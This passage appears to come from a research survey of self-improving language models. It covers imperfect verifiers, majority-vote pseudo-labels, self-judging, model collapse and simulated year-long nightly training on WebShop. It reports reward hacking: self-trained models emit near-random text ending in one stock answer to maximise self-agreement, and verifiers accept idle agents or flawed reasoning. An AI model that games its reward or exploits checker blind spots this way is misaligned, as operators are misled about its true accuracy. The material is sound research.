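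| Rounds completed | Right answers | Blind-spot errors | Answers the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 2.0% | 47.0% |
| 1 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 89.7% | 10.3% | 91.0% |
| 20 | 75.2% | 24.8% | 92.5% |
| 31 | 48.8% | 51.2% | 95.1% |
| 50 | 11.4% | 88.6% | 98.9% |

The first round almost doubles accuracy, and every later round lowers it. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so an operator who watched only that number would think the model was still improving.

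The crossover depends heavily on how often the verifier rejects right answers. If it accepted 99% of them, the crossover would take 321 rounds. It also matters whether the rejections are random. Suppose the verifier always accepted the same 90% of right answers, perhaps those in a standard format, and always rejected the rest. After one round, all the remaining right answers would pass, and accuracy would stay at 95.7%. Blind-spot errors increase relative to right answers only while the verifier accepts them at a higher rate.

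If the filter's errors are random, wrong answers take over only if they pass more often than right ones ($b > a$). For example, if right answers pass 90% of the time and every wrong answer has a fresh 5% chance of passing, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 18. Accuracy rises from 50% to 94.7% after one round and to 99.7% after two.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same boundary for a common form of reinforcement learning, which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. If $w$ is the model's chance of a wrong answer, then

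$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{a-b}{\sigma} \, w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward and $\eta$ sets the speed. Wrong answers die out if $a > b$, stay level if $a = b$, and take over if $a < b$. When Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the test results for a 3-billion-parameter model learning Python, they saw the same change of direction.

In the theory, random errors slow learning without changing the final result. But with a fixed training budget, slower learning produces a worse model. In those experiments, with $a - b = 0.3$, the model scored between 14.6 and 16.0, compared with 20.8 under clean rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi. False accepts did more damage than the same amount of false rejects.

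### Do blind-spot errors grow in real models?

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how often verifiers accept wrong answers in cascades, where a cheap model answers first and a verifier decides whether to pass the question to an expensive one. They used maths problems with known answers but hid the answers from the verifier. With gpt-4o-mini as the verifier, the share of wrong answers accepted on GSM8K rose from 12% for a student model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. The most likely reason is that a stronger model makes subtler mistakes. This suggests that a loop that improves its model may also make its verifier less reliable.

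On hard competition problems, using a stronger verifier cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to between 5% and 9%. But stronger verifiers also rejected many right answers. One rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. In a cascade, every rejection means paying to run the expensive model. Strictness does less harm in a training loop that ignores rejected answers, because each rejection loses only a possible training example.

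Rajput and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the expensive model's corrections of the student's rejected answers. The verifier's estimate of the system's error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%, because the verifier cannot count errors it does not detect. Accepted errors did not make the student worse, since it never trained on accepted answers. The result comes from one training run, but the estimate was already far too low before the student got worse, at 3% against a true rate of 14%.

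Training on accepted answers was tested only in a simulation, with a simple classifier and 20 repetitions. Without training, 33.4% of the answers delivered to users were wrong. Training only on rejected answers that an expert had corrected reduced this to 24.9%, while training on both corrected and accepted answers reduced it to 29.6%. The errors among the accepted answers therefore made the improvement smaller but did not reverse it, because learning from the corrections also fixed some mistakes in the blind spot. A pure self-training loop has no expert to supply those corrections.

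Chuyifei Zhang's experiment with the MBPP exercises is the most direct test on language models of whether false accepts compound. One group of models trained with the original tests as the verifier, and the other with a larger set of tests. Both groups used the same 250 exercises, 1.5-billion-parameter starting model and five random seeds. If false accepts compound, the group verified with the original tests should have produced more of them over time.

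The share of accepted programs that failed the larger tests (false accepts) did not grow measurably. It went from 14.5% to 15.2% over 400 training steps, a change within the noise, and it also did not grow when training continued to 800 steps. On exercises outside the training set, the two groups finished 0.20 percentage points apart. The model did train on real errors, since about 48% of the false accepts turned out on close inspection to be wrong programs. In most of the others, the larger tests were at fault.

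The idealised example helps to explain this. Unit tests give the same program the same result every time, and they rarely reject a correct one at random. Correct programs and false accepts therefore earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push training towards either. The starting models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. However, the models in this experiment were small, and a larger model might learn to produce false accepts deliberately.

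Chuyifei Zhang also found a way to predict where false accepts will come from, using little compute. Before training, he sampled 16 programs per exercise and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. On exercises with at least one such program, 45.9% of the programs accepted during training were false accepts, compared with 2.1% on the others. An operator could therefore repair the worst test suites first. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing 18 of them would remove about half of the false accepts.

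### Right answers with wrong steps

Even a filter that uses an answer key can let through unsound reasoning, because it checks only the final answer. A model might write that 9 × 5 = 50, make a second mistake that cancels the first, and finish with the right answer. This solution passes every time, and the model then trains on the bad arithmetic.

Xinyu Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tests a stricter filter called Verified Self-Improvement. A solution must reach the right answer and pass three more checks:

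1. A computer-algebra program recalculates every sum it can find in the text, and at least 80% must be correct.
2. Named quantities must not change abruptly between distant steps.
3. Counts must be whole numbers and not negative, and parts must add up to the whole where the program can tell.

In the first round, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 school-maths problems. Of the 46,836 solutions with the right answer, the extra checks rejected 34%. Training then continued for five rounds, each building on the last, with these scores on separate GSM8K problems:

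| What the filter requires | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Right answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Right answer and sound steps | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

Filtering by the answer key alone did slightly better in the first round, when it also supplied 50% more training examples than the stricter filter. The stricter filter did better in later rounds, which fits the idea that flawed reasoning accumulates. On Math-500, which was not used in training, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 51.2% with the stricter filter and to 46.2% with the answer key alone.

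Some of the improvement may simply come from the model learning to finish in time. It normally reasons at length, but the tests cut it off after 2,048 tokens, and it was trained on solutions that fit within 1,536. Learning to finish in time would help under both filters, so it does not easily explain the 5.2-point gap between them.

The checks are also crude. About 22% of the solutions with right answers contained no arithmetic the program could read, so they passed the first check automatically. The method also needs an answer key, so it suits training on known problems better than on users' new questions.

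### When a model writes the verifier

Most tasks that users bring to a deployed model have no answer key or test suite. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write a verifier for each task from its description and starting files, without seeing a solution or any attempt. They then ran the verifiers on reference solutions, damaged copies of those solutions, and runs in which the agent did nothing.

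These verifiers were mostly too strict. On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the verifiers that Veritas wrote accepted 45% of the reference solutions. They rejected 97% of the empty runs and 89% of the damaged or incomplete solutions. For seven other agents, the acceptance rate for reference solutions was between 30% and 42%, in some cases because the agent failed to deliver a working verifier.

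With $a = 0.45$ and $b = 0.11$, a model that solves 30% of its tasks would have a lesson precision of about 64%. Real attempts may contain subtler mistakes than the damaged solutions did, so the precision could be lower. Zhang, Bai and colleagues have not yet used these verifiers to train a model.

The official verifiers that came with the benchmarks tended to err in the other direction:

- In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 verifiers accepted a wrong result or rejected a right one. One gave full marks to a data-processing job that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".
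- In τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, an agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 of 146 tasks.
- In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, 36 of 106 verifiers gave full marks to the reference solution after the researchers had removed a piece of it.

In a training loop, these lenient verifiers are more dangerous than strict ones. Strict verifiers discard some good answers, but with lenient ones the model learns from unfinished work.

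### Does verification prevent model collapse?

Model collapse is the decline of generative models that train repeatedly on model-generated data. Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known in 2024 by showing that repeated training on unfiltered output distorts the data and gradually removes its rarer parts.

A simple case shows how variety can shrink without any mistaken answers. Take 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 numbers from that, and repeat. Because each sample is finite, each fit underestimates the variance by 1% on average, and after 100 rounds the expected variance is 37% of the original. Extreme values become rare and then vanish, and later rounds can't recover them.

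The main reply is that this argument assumes each generation throws away the real data. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that several later studies found that accumulating data across rounds, or mixing in fresh real data, keeps the errors bounded. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a bell-curve model if synthetic data replaces all the real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes this result.

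Researchers still disagree about how much synthetic data is safe. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion can cause collapse. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data retained, and how the sample size changes from round to round.

Keeping real data can prevent decline, but it doesn't explain how a model could improve by training on its own answers. For that, something has to add information, and a verifier can do so. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, showed that even an imperfect one may be enough. They analysed a classifier with two possible labels and unlimited synthetic data. In the notation used above, the classifier becomes perfect if the generator's error rate is below

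$$\frac{1}{1 + b/a}$$

and learns exactly the wrong labels if the error rate is higher. At this threshold, $pa$ equals $(1-p)b$, so lesson precision is 50%. The sharp switch occurs because there is only one wrong label, so all the errors push the classifier the same way. With many possible wrong answers, they need not. Real training can also fail well before the verifier is that bad. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, scoring models with an accuracy of 81% or less left the trained model worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it.

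Yi and colleagues ask where repeated filtering leads in the long run. In their model, the truth is a set of numbers $\theta^*$, and the verifier accepts data that fit its own belief $\theta_c$ closely enough. With enough accepted data in each round, the model's estimate moves towards $\theta_c$. If $D_k$ is the expected squared distance between the two after $k$ rounds, then

$$D_k \le \rho^{2k} D_0 + \text{sampling noise}, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1$$

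Suppose the true value is 10, but the verifier checks answers against 11, and the model's first estimate is 8. If each round halves the distance to 11, the estimates are 8, 9.5, 10.25, 10.63, 10.81 and so on. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds and then rises towards 1, so the model ends up more accurate than it started but less accurate than it was after round two. A stricter verifier only makes the estimates approach 11 faster.

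Yi and colleagues' experiments partly match this. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its own images that a separate classifier scored as most realistic. The generator reached 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the filter, quality collapsed. With a weaker classifier, quality levelled off early or got worse. A small language model trained on its own best news summaries also improved and then levelled off over 15 rounds, but its unfiltered version stayed near its starting score instead of collapsing.

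*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that if each organisation filters synthetic data using only its own limited examples, the filter removes the diversity that repeated training needs. A verifier with similarly narrow knowledge could therefore speed up collapse even if it accepted only correct answers.

A deployed self-training loop has an advantage over the classic collapse experiments because users keep supplying real questions and only the answers are synthetic. If the verifier is a test suite or an answer key, it also adds outside information in every round. Results on verified data are therefore more relevant than results on unfiltered data, and the verifier's bias is a greater concern than a gradual loss of variety in the questions.

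A stricter filter can increase the error even when the verifier makes no mistakes. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a linear model with a verifier that compares each answer with the truth and accepts any within a distance $\delta$ of it. If training updates all the weights and $\delta$ is small enough compared with the randomness in the answers, repeated rounds shrink the original error geometrically. If some weights stay frozen, reducing $\delta$ can lower the error at first and then raise it. A stricter filter leaves fewer examples, and errors in the frozen weights affect which ones pass. Training an adapter also leaves the original weights frozen, so a moderate threshold may work better there than the strictest available.

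## What happens when the model judges its own answers?

Few users' questions come with an answer key or a test suite, so an operator who wants to train on them needs another way to check the answers. People could label some of the model's replies, but labelling is expensive. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds that reliable labels become harder to get as models match or overtake human experts.

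The alternative is to use the model as its own verifier. There are three main ways to do this:

- **Majority vote.** The model answers the same question many times, and the trainer treats the most common final answer as correct.
- **Critique.** The model reads a finished answer and judges whether it is right.
- **A trained verifier.** Developers train a copy of the model to check answers, and use its verdicts or comments to train the copy that answers.

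In each case the model draws on much the same knowledge to answer and to judge, so one error in that knowledge can make both the answer and the judgment wrong. Voting also works only where a program can check whether two answers match, as with numbers or multiple-choice options.

### How a vote becomes a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), trained models on test questions without access to the correct answers. Each question goes through four steps:

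1. The model writes 64 answers.
2. A program extracts the final answers and picks the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. The trainer keeps 32 of the answers and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
4. The trainer updates the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

On the next pass through the questions, the updated model votes again, so the pseudo-labels can change as the model does.

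In this example with invented numbers, the model answers each of three questions ten times. Suppose each of four updates doubles the odds of the most common answer, and the other answers keep their proportions to one another.

| Question | Votes for the right answer | Votes for wrong answers | Pseudo-label | Correct rewards | Share of right answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3, 1 | Right | 10 of 10 | 60% → 96% |
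| B | 3 | 5, 1, 1 | Wrong | 2 of 10 | 30% → 3.5% |
| C | 1 | 2, and seven with 1 each | Wrong | 7 of 10 | 10% → 2.5% |

Training takes the model from usually right to almost always right on question A. On question B, the same procedure nearly eliminates a correct answer that the model used to give three times in ten. Each question has a clear winner, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the vote counts alone.

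Question C illustrates what Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". The pseudo-label is wrong, but most of the wrong answers differ from it and so correctly receive a reward of 0. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were.

That second figure makes the training signal look safer than it is. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, point out that the usual training algorithm scales rewards within each group of answers. If a share $f$ of the answers receives the reward, each of those answers gets the weight

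$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}$$

and each of the others gets $-\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$. On question C, $f$ is 0.2, so the two answers that match the wrong label have a weight of 2 each, while the other eight have −0.5. The weaker the agreement, the harder each rewarded answer pulls on the model.

The original results nevertheless showed large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 31.1% to 54.9% on average over four benchmarks. It declined only on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Trained models also beat the majority vote of the original model, so they had done more than learn to repeat its most common answers.

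These scores come from the questions used in training, although training on one benchmark also improved results on others. Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish answers before the token cut-off. On the easiest level of Math-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially scored 25.9%, less than on the next three levels. Its answers on that level averaged 2,339 tokens, with a cut-off at 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2% and its answers averaged 624 tokens.

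### What happens when training continues

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used almost the same reward but tested the model on separate competition problems. For comparison, they also trained a second model on the true answers. With two of the three training sets, the self-trained model's peak score matched the second model's. With each of the three, its peak score was roughly double its score before training.

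The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 competition problems. On this set, the self-trained model peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the model trained with the true answers kept improving slowly. Each update used 16 problems, so the peak came after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the end of the first pass. New questions therefore do not prevent collapse.

As accuracy fell, the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped, and so did its KL divergence from the base model. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. A small KL penalty throughout training did not prevent this collapse. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when accuracy peaks on a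 small set of questions with known answers. This works, but it requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid.

He et al. found the same rise and fall across a range of methods that reward either agreement between answers or the model's confidence in them. In their analysis, all such rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences. The timing of the collapse depends much more on how well the model's initial confidence matches correctness than on engineering choices. They found that training on small sets of questions was safer, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong.

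A small set is not always safe, though. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. The share of samples that gave the most common answer climbed towards 100%, while the pseudo-labels stayed almost entirely wrong. Accuracy fell to zero, but it had started at only 0.8%. The model also made 240 passes over the questions, far more than most operators would attempt.

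The same model's score fell much further on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The method of Zuo and colleagues lowered it from 39.5% to 10.9%, about what guessing among ten options would give.

Wang and colleagues report the score at the end of a fixed training budget, not the best score along the way, because an operator without labels would not know when to stop. Across five models and six benchmarks, majority voting improved the model in 23 of the 30 combinations and collapsed in three, while a method that rewards the model's confidence collapsed in 11. The seven combinations in which voting did not improve the model all involved general-purpose models with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

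Sampling more answers for each vote would not have prevented the failures. Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may miss that answer. More samples reduce only the second error. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model chooses the right one 40% of the time. A majority vote among 5 samples is wrong 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

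Their own method updates the model more cautiously when agreement is weak and replays answers on which the model was once unanimous. It matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of the 30 combinations. It collapsed on AIME 2025 with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, as would be expected, since it targets only the sampling error.

### Can better voting rules prevent this?

Researchers have proposed several repairs. Three of them allow a similar comparison with ordinary majority voting, on a hard test and an easier one:

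| Repair | Model | AIME, voting → repair | Math-500, voting → repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code to check answers | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% → 20.8% (2024) | 73.0% → 74.6% |
| Abstaining and negative labels | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.6% → 8.4% (2025) | 66.9% → 68.2% |
| Slowly updated teacher | Qwen3-8B-Base | 15.8% → 14.5% (2024) | 79.8% → 80.8% |

An AIME paper from one year has only 30 questions, so five points is one or two questions.

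#### Running code

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use evidence from outside the model. A language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's final answer, that answer gets extra votes. Suppose an answer that passes this check counts as five votes. On question B, if two of the three right answers pass and none of the wrong ones do, the right answer wins by 11 votes to 5.

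This is the only one of the three repairs that can overturn a confident wrong majority with new information. Average gains for the five models tested ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 points. The Math-500 improvement in the table is smaller than the variation between runs, which was over 3 points, while the AIME improvement is more than twice the variation. The program mostly catches calculation errors. If the solution sets up the wrong equation, a program that translates it faithfully will solve the same equation and confirm the wrong answer.

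#### Abstaining when agreement is weak

Yan and colleagues accept a pseudo-label only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, the trainer rewards no answer, but it can still penalise answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes and that the model wrote with above-average uncertainty.

In the invented example, this rule keeps the correct label on question A and rejects the wrong one on question C. It also accepts the wrong label on question B, which has 50% of the votes and a 20-point lead, so abstaining protects against weak majorities but not against wrong answers that win by a clear margin.

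The negative labels mattered more than the abstentions. Without the negative labels, the score on AIME 2025 fell from 8.4% to 1.2%, below the untrained model's 1.9%. Without the stricter voting rule, it fell to 3.9%. Dropping the stricter rule made almost no difference on AMC, an easier competition.

The rule can also be too strict. On Minerva, a set of physics-based problems, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 29.5% with the rule and 31.6% with ordinary voting. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model lacked physics knowledge, and that rounding and equivalent formulas split the votes for correct answers. With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the stricter method reached 41.6% on Minerva, while ordinary voting peaked at 14.5% and then deteriorated.

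#### A slower teacher

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) take the votes from a second copy of the model, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's. If the first copy suddenly starts giving one stock answer to everything, the teacher's votes don't change for a while, so the stock answer earns no reward.

The teacher eventually follows its student. If it moves 1% of the remaining distance at each step, it gets halfway to a stationary student in 69 steps. It also starts with the same errors as the student, so it would vote for the same wrong answer on question B. Compared with ordinary voting, the score rose from 49.1% to 53.5% on AMC and from 89.8% to 92.4% on GSM8K, but fell slightly on AIME.

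Another variant takes the pseudo-label for each question from a vote among the model's answers to a rephrased version of it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a method of this kind collapsed in three of the 30 combinations, as often as ordinary voting did.

#### Checking only when the vote is uncertain

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) combined voting with critique in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*. They measured how often the model's own checks chose a better pseudo-label than the vote did. Checking improved label accuracy by up to about 5 percentage points when agreement was low, but added almost nothing when agreement was medium or high.

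Their method therefore asks the model to check the leading candidates only when agreement is low, and skips the update if none passes. At medium or high agreement, it uses the vote. At high agreement, it also uses the result to train the model to check answers.

This method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 9.8 points compared with the method of Zuo and colleagues. Some of that gain may come from a separate bonus for solutions of unusual length, meant to keep the model's reasoning varied. The method is again vulnerable to confident mistakes. If the model's attempts agree on a wrong answer, the method accepts it without a check and then trains the checker to approve it.

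### When is checking more reliable than answering?

Self-judgment can help if the model recognises right answers better than it produces them. In some tasks, checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, finding the two prime factors of 1,591 takes a search, while checking that they are 37 and 43 takes one multiplication. But finding the flaw in a plausible proof may be as hard as writing a correct one.

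Comparing a model's accuracy at answering with its accuracy at judging can be misleading. If a model answers 30% of questions correctly, a checker that rejects everything is right 70% of the time but useless. A useful checker must accept a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones ($a > b$ in the precision formula from the previous section). This must hold on each question, because an average can hide exceptions. On question B, for example, the vote accepts none of the three right answers and five of the seven wrong ones.

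*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) provides the best evidence that critique can meet this condition without an answer key. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and checked each one in three ways. It guessed the question from the solution and compared the guess with the real question, looked for factual and logical errors, and judged whether the answer was correct. It ran each check five times, and a solution had to pass all 15 runs.

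Requiring a solution to pass all 15 checks is very strict. If each check independently passed 95% of right solutions, only 46% would pass all 15, which helps explain why the method needs several attempts per question. Repeating the check removes wrong answers that the model accepts only some of the time, but not blind-spot errors, which it accepts consistently.

After one round of fine-tuning on the accepted solutions, Qwen3-4B improved from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another mathematics competition. The 16.7-point gain in the abstract is the sum of these two gains; their average is 8.4 points. The average gains were 5.6 points in science and 4.2 in coding. All the test questions were separate from the training questions.

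The results depended on the filter. In coding, training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse than it was at the start. In mathematics, simply asking whether each solution was correct, also five times, gave an average gain of 4.9 points instead of 8.4. Lee and Liang did use known answers to a separate set of questions to decide which version of the trained model to keep.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found that when a model revised its solutions in response to its own criticism, the untrained checker's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stalled. To improve the checker, they showed one copy of the model a reference solution, which makes errors much easier to find. They then trained another copy to give the same feedback without seeing the reference.

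The test used problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than one in five attempts. After 20 rounds of feedback and revision, it solved 27.4% of them with the trained checker and 20.6% with the untrained one. These rounds revised the solutions without updating the weights.

Wu and Raghunathan then trained a stronger version of the model to use the feedback. Its first-attempt success rate without a checker rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. The same amount of additional ordinary training did not improve it.

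This method needs labels, because the checker learned from reference solutions and the answering model's reward depended on the true final answers. Self-criticism can evidently be useful as advice when the reward comes from a more reliable source. When the model received its own untrained criticism instead of the trained checker's, its first-attempt success across all the test problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, almost as much as with the checker (31.2%).

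The gains come from very different amounts of training, and none of these experiments resembles the year-long runs discussed in the next section:

| Study | True answers used in training | Training behind the result |
|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues; Yan and colleagues; Liao and colleagues | None | 80 passes over each AIME paper, 10 over Math-500 |
| Shafayat and colleagues | None | Peak after 400–600 updates on DAPO, then collapse |
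| Wang and colleagues | None | 240 passes over each AIME paper, 40 over Math-500 |
| Lee and Liang | Only to choose which version to keep | One round of fine-tuning |
| Wu and Raghunathan | Reference solutions and final answers | One round for the checker, then one for the answering model |

A model that improves in the first round may not improve in the tenth, because getting better at answering does not necessarily make it better at checking answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to solve mathematics problems and then had them judge another model's solutions. The share judged correctly rose from 45.6% before training to 46.0% after it for the smallest model, fell from 59.8% to 55.2% for the middle one, and rose from 64.5% to 68.8% for the largest.

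Training the same models only to judge solutions raised these scores to 62.3%, 65.7% and 69.5%. It also made them about as good at solving problems as the models trained for that. An operator could therefore train the checker alongside the answering model, but Chen and colleagues used reference answers to mark each judgment right or wrong. Without such answers, the checker would have to learn from labels the model itself produced, as in Li and colleagues' method.

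## What happens over weeks and months of updates?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few rounds or a few hundred updates. A model that trains every night completes five rounds within a week, and errors too small to notice by then can still add up later. Kongsilp tested this in 127 simulated deployments of small models that lasted from 14 days to a year.

### A simulated year of nightly training

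Most of the runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1,000 products. The model receives a request, such as men's loafers in a certain size and below a certain price, and has 15 steps in which to search, browse and buy something. WebShop scores the purchase from 0 to 1 according to how well it matches the request. Each simulated day goes as follows:

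1. The model attempts 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each result.
2. A judge, which is Kongsilp's term for the verifier, selects the attempts that become lessons.
3. At night, the trainer updates a rank-8 adapter with a learning rate of 0.0001, for at most 40 steps. It replays the 150 most recent training examples. Each step of a shopping attempt is one example, so these cover roughly the last 40 to 50 lessons.
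4. The next morning, the updated model takes a test of 50 tasks that it never trains on. Its score is the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Nothing resets the adapter between nights.

Before any training, the model scored about 13. The first experiment compared four judges with no training at all, in five 14-day runs each:

| Judge | How it selects lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
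| True outcome | Accepts an attempt if WebShop's score is at least 0.5 | 63.2 |
| User's stated verdict | Accepts an attempt if the simulated user chose to praise it | 41.6 |
| Model alone | The model reviews its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| Model with the user's words | The same, but the model also sees what the user said | 23.1 |
| None | No training | 14.2 |

With the true outcome as judge, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged themselves also improved quickly. After a week they averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. By day 14, all nine of these runs had fallen below their day-7 scores, one of them to 0. (A tenth run crashed early.)

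Filtering by the stated verdict kept at most seven attempts per run, all successful. Three of the five runs still reached 54 to 61, while the other two stayed near the starting level. Training on a few successful attempts can therefore be enough to teach this task.

To see whether self-judged models would recover, Kongsilp ran five of them for 365 days, using the version that sees the user's words. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6 but fell to 15 by day 14, no better than before training. After a year it was 5, and three of the five runs scored 0. One run judged by the true outcome reached 64 on day 14, stayed between 55 and 64 for the rest of the year, and finished at 61. By then it had taken up to 14,600 gradient steps, so a long series of updates does not by itself ruin a model on the task it practises. However, this was a single run, and it started repeating old tasks after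 about day 227, when WebShop ran out of new ones.

Yi and colleagues' analysis of biased verifiers predicts a similar rise and fall, as the model first improves and then takes on the verifier's errors. Their verifier stays fixed, whereas in the self-judged runs the model being trained was also the judge, so its judgment could get worse too.

#### Slower learning and frozen adapters

Perhaps the adapter was simply overwriting what it had learned. Kongsilp therefore tried four designs on models that judged themselves with the user's words, again in five 14-day runs each:

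- one adapter that trains every night at the same learning rate, as in the other experiments
- one adapter whose learning rate halves every four days
- a new rank-8 adapter every two days, with the older ones frozen
- the same, but with each new adapter smaller than the last, from rank 8 down to rank 1

All four designs averaged between 46 and 53 on day 7 and between 26 and 38 on day 14. The decline continued even though the halving schedule had cut the learning rate to an eighth of its original value by day 12. A lower learning rate reduces the damage from a wrong lesson at each step, but the lesson still pushes the model in the wrong direction. Across the 14-day experiments, 17% to 47% of the lessons in self-judged runs came from failed attempts, those scoring below 0.5. The comparison therefore does not show how well these designs would protect old skills if the lessons were correct.

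#### What the model learned

Nearly all of the improvement on WebShop came from learning to finish a purchase. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of the test tasks and usually ran out of steps in the rest. After 14 days of training, using the true outcome to judge its attempts, it bought something in 99% of them. The average score of a purchase fell from 67 to 63, so the model did not get better at choosing products. The overall test score rose from about 13 (19% of 67) to about 62 (99% of 63).

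Likewise, a collapsed model has almost stopped buying. The 12 runs that had collapsed by day 14 made a purchase in only 4% of the test tasks. A few examples can probably teach or undo a habit like this more easily than a subtler skill, so gains and collapses may not happen as quickly in other work.

Kongsilp used the retries and preference pairs described earlier with every judge except the true outcome, so training on preference pairs may have contributed to the decline of the self-judged models. Kongsilp did not test a self-judge without retries or the true outcome with retries.

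### Can users' reactions serve as a filter?

Users react to a model's work at no extra cost to the operator, and their reactions do not depend on the model's own judgment, but the operator has to interpret them. Kongsilp trained a separate 0.6-billion-parameter classifier to do this and kept it frozen throughout each run. The classifier receives the user's request, words and next move, but never the model's work or the result. It can accept an attempt, reject it, or abstain if the reaction is unclear.

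There were three versions of this classifier, each meant to fix a weakness of the one before:

| How the classifier learned | Simulated user | Scores on day 14 (five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction labels from one dataset | Uses one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome | Four at 34–59, one at 6 |
| Labels from a 32-billion-parameter model | Reacts more as people do | Two at 55–57, three at 0–3 |
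| The same, plus a check that the reaction is a clear verdict | Reacts more as people do | Four at 53–60, one at 0 |

The more realistic users had varied personalities, and another language model wrote their words. When the model bought nothing, they gave up half the time, often politely. One user, who had asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, left after saying "thank you so much for trying to help me". The second classifier gave this reaction the top score with 92% confidence, so the model was trained on the failed attempt.

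In three of its five runs, the model learned from between one and three such farewells on the first night. Scores in these runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. Once a model stops buying, it has no new successes to learn from, but its failures keep producing polite farewells. Failures made up 96–100% of all the lessons in these runs.

The third classifier first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort do not count. On 589 recorded farewells and polite complaints, it mistook 1.0% for approval, compared with 15.8% for the second classifier. It also missed real approval more often, recognizing 59% of plain acceptances compared with 70%.

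A false-accept rate of 1% still left a real chance of collapse. If the untrained model buys as rarely in practice as it does in tests, users give up on about 12 of the first day's 30 tasks. The second classifier would accept about two of those failures. The third, with its 1% rate, would accept at least one about 11% of the time, so the chance of this happening in at least one of five runs is close to 50%. It happened in one run, which fell to 0 after learning from a single farewell.

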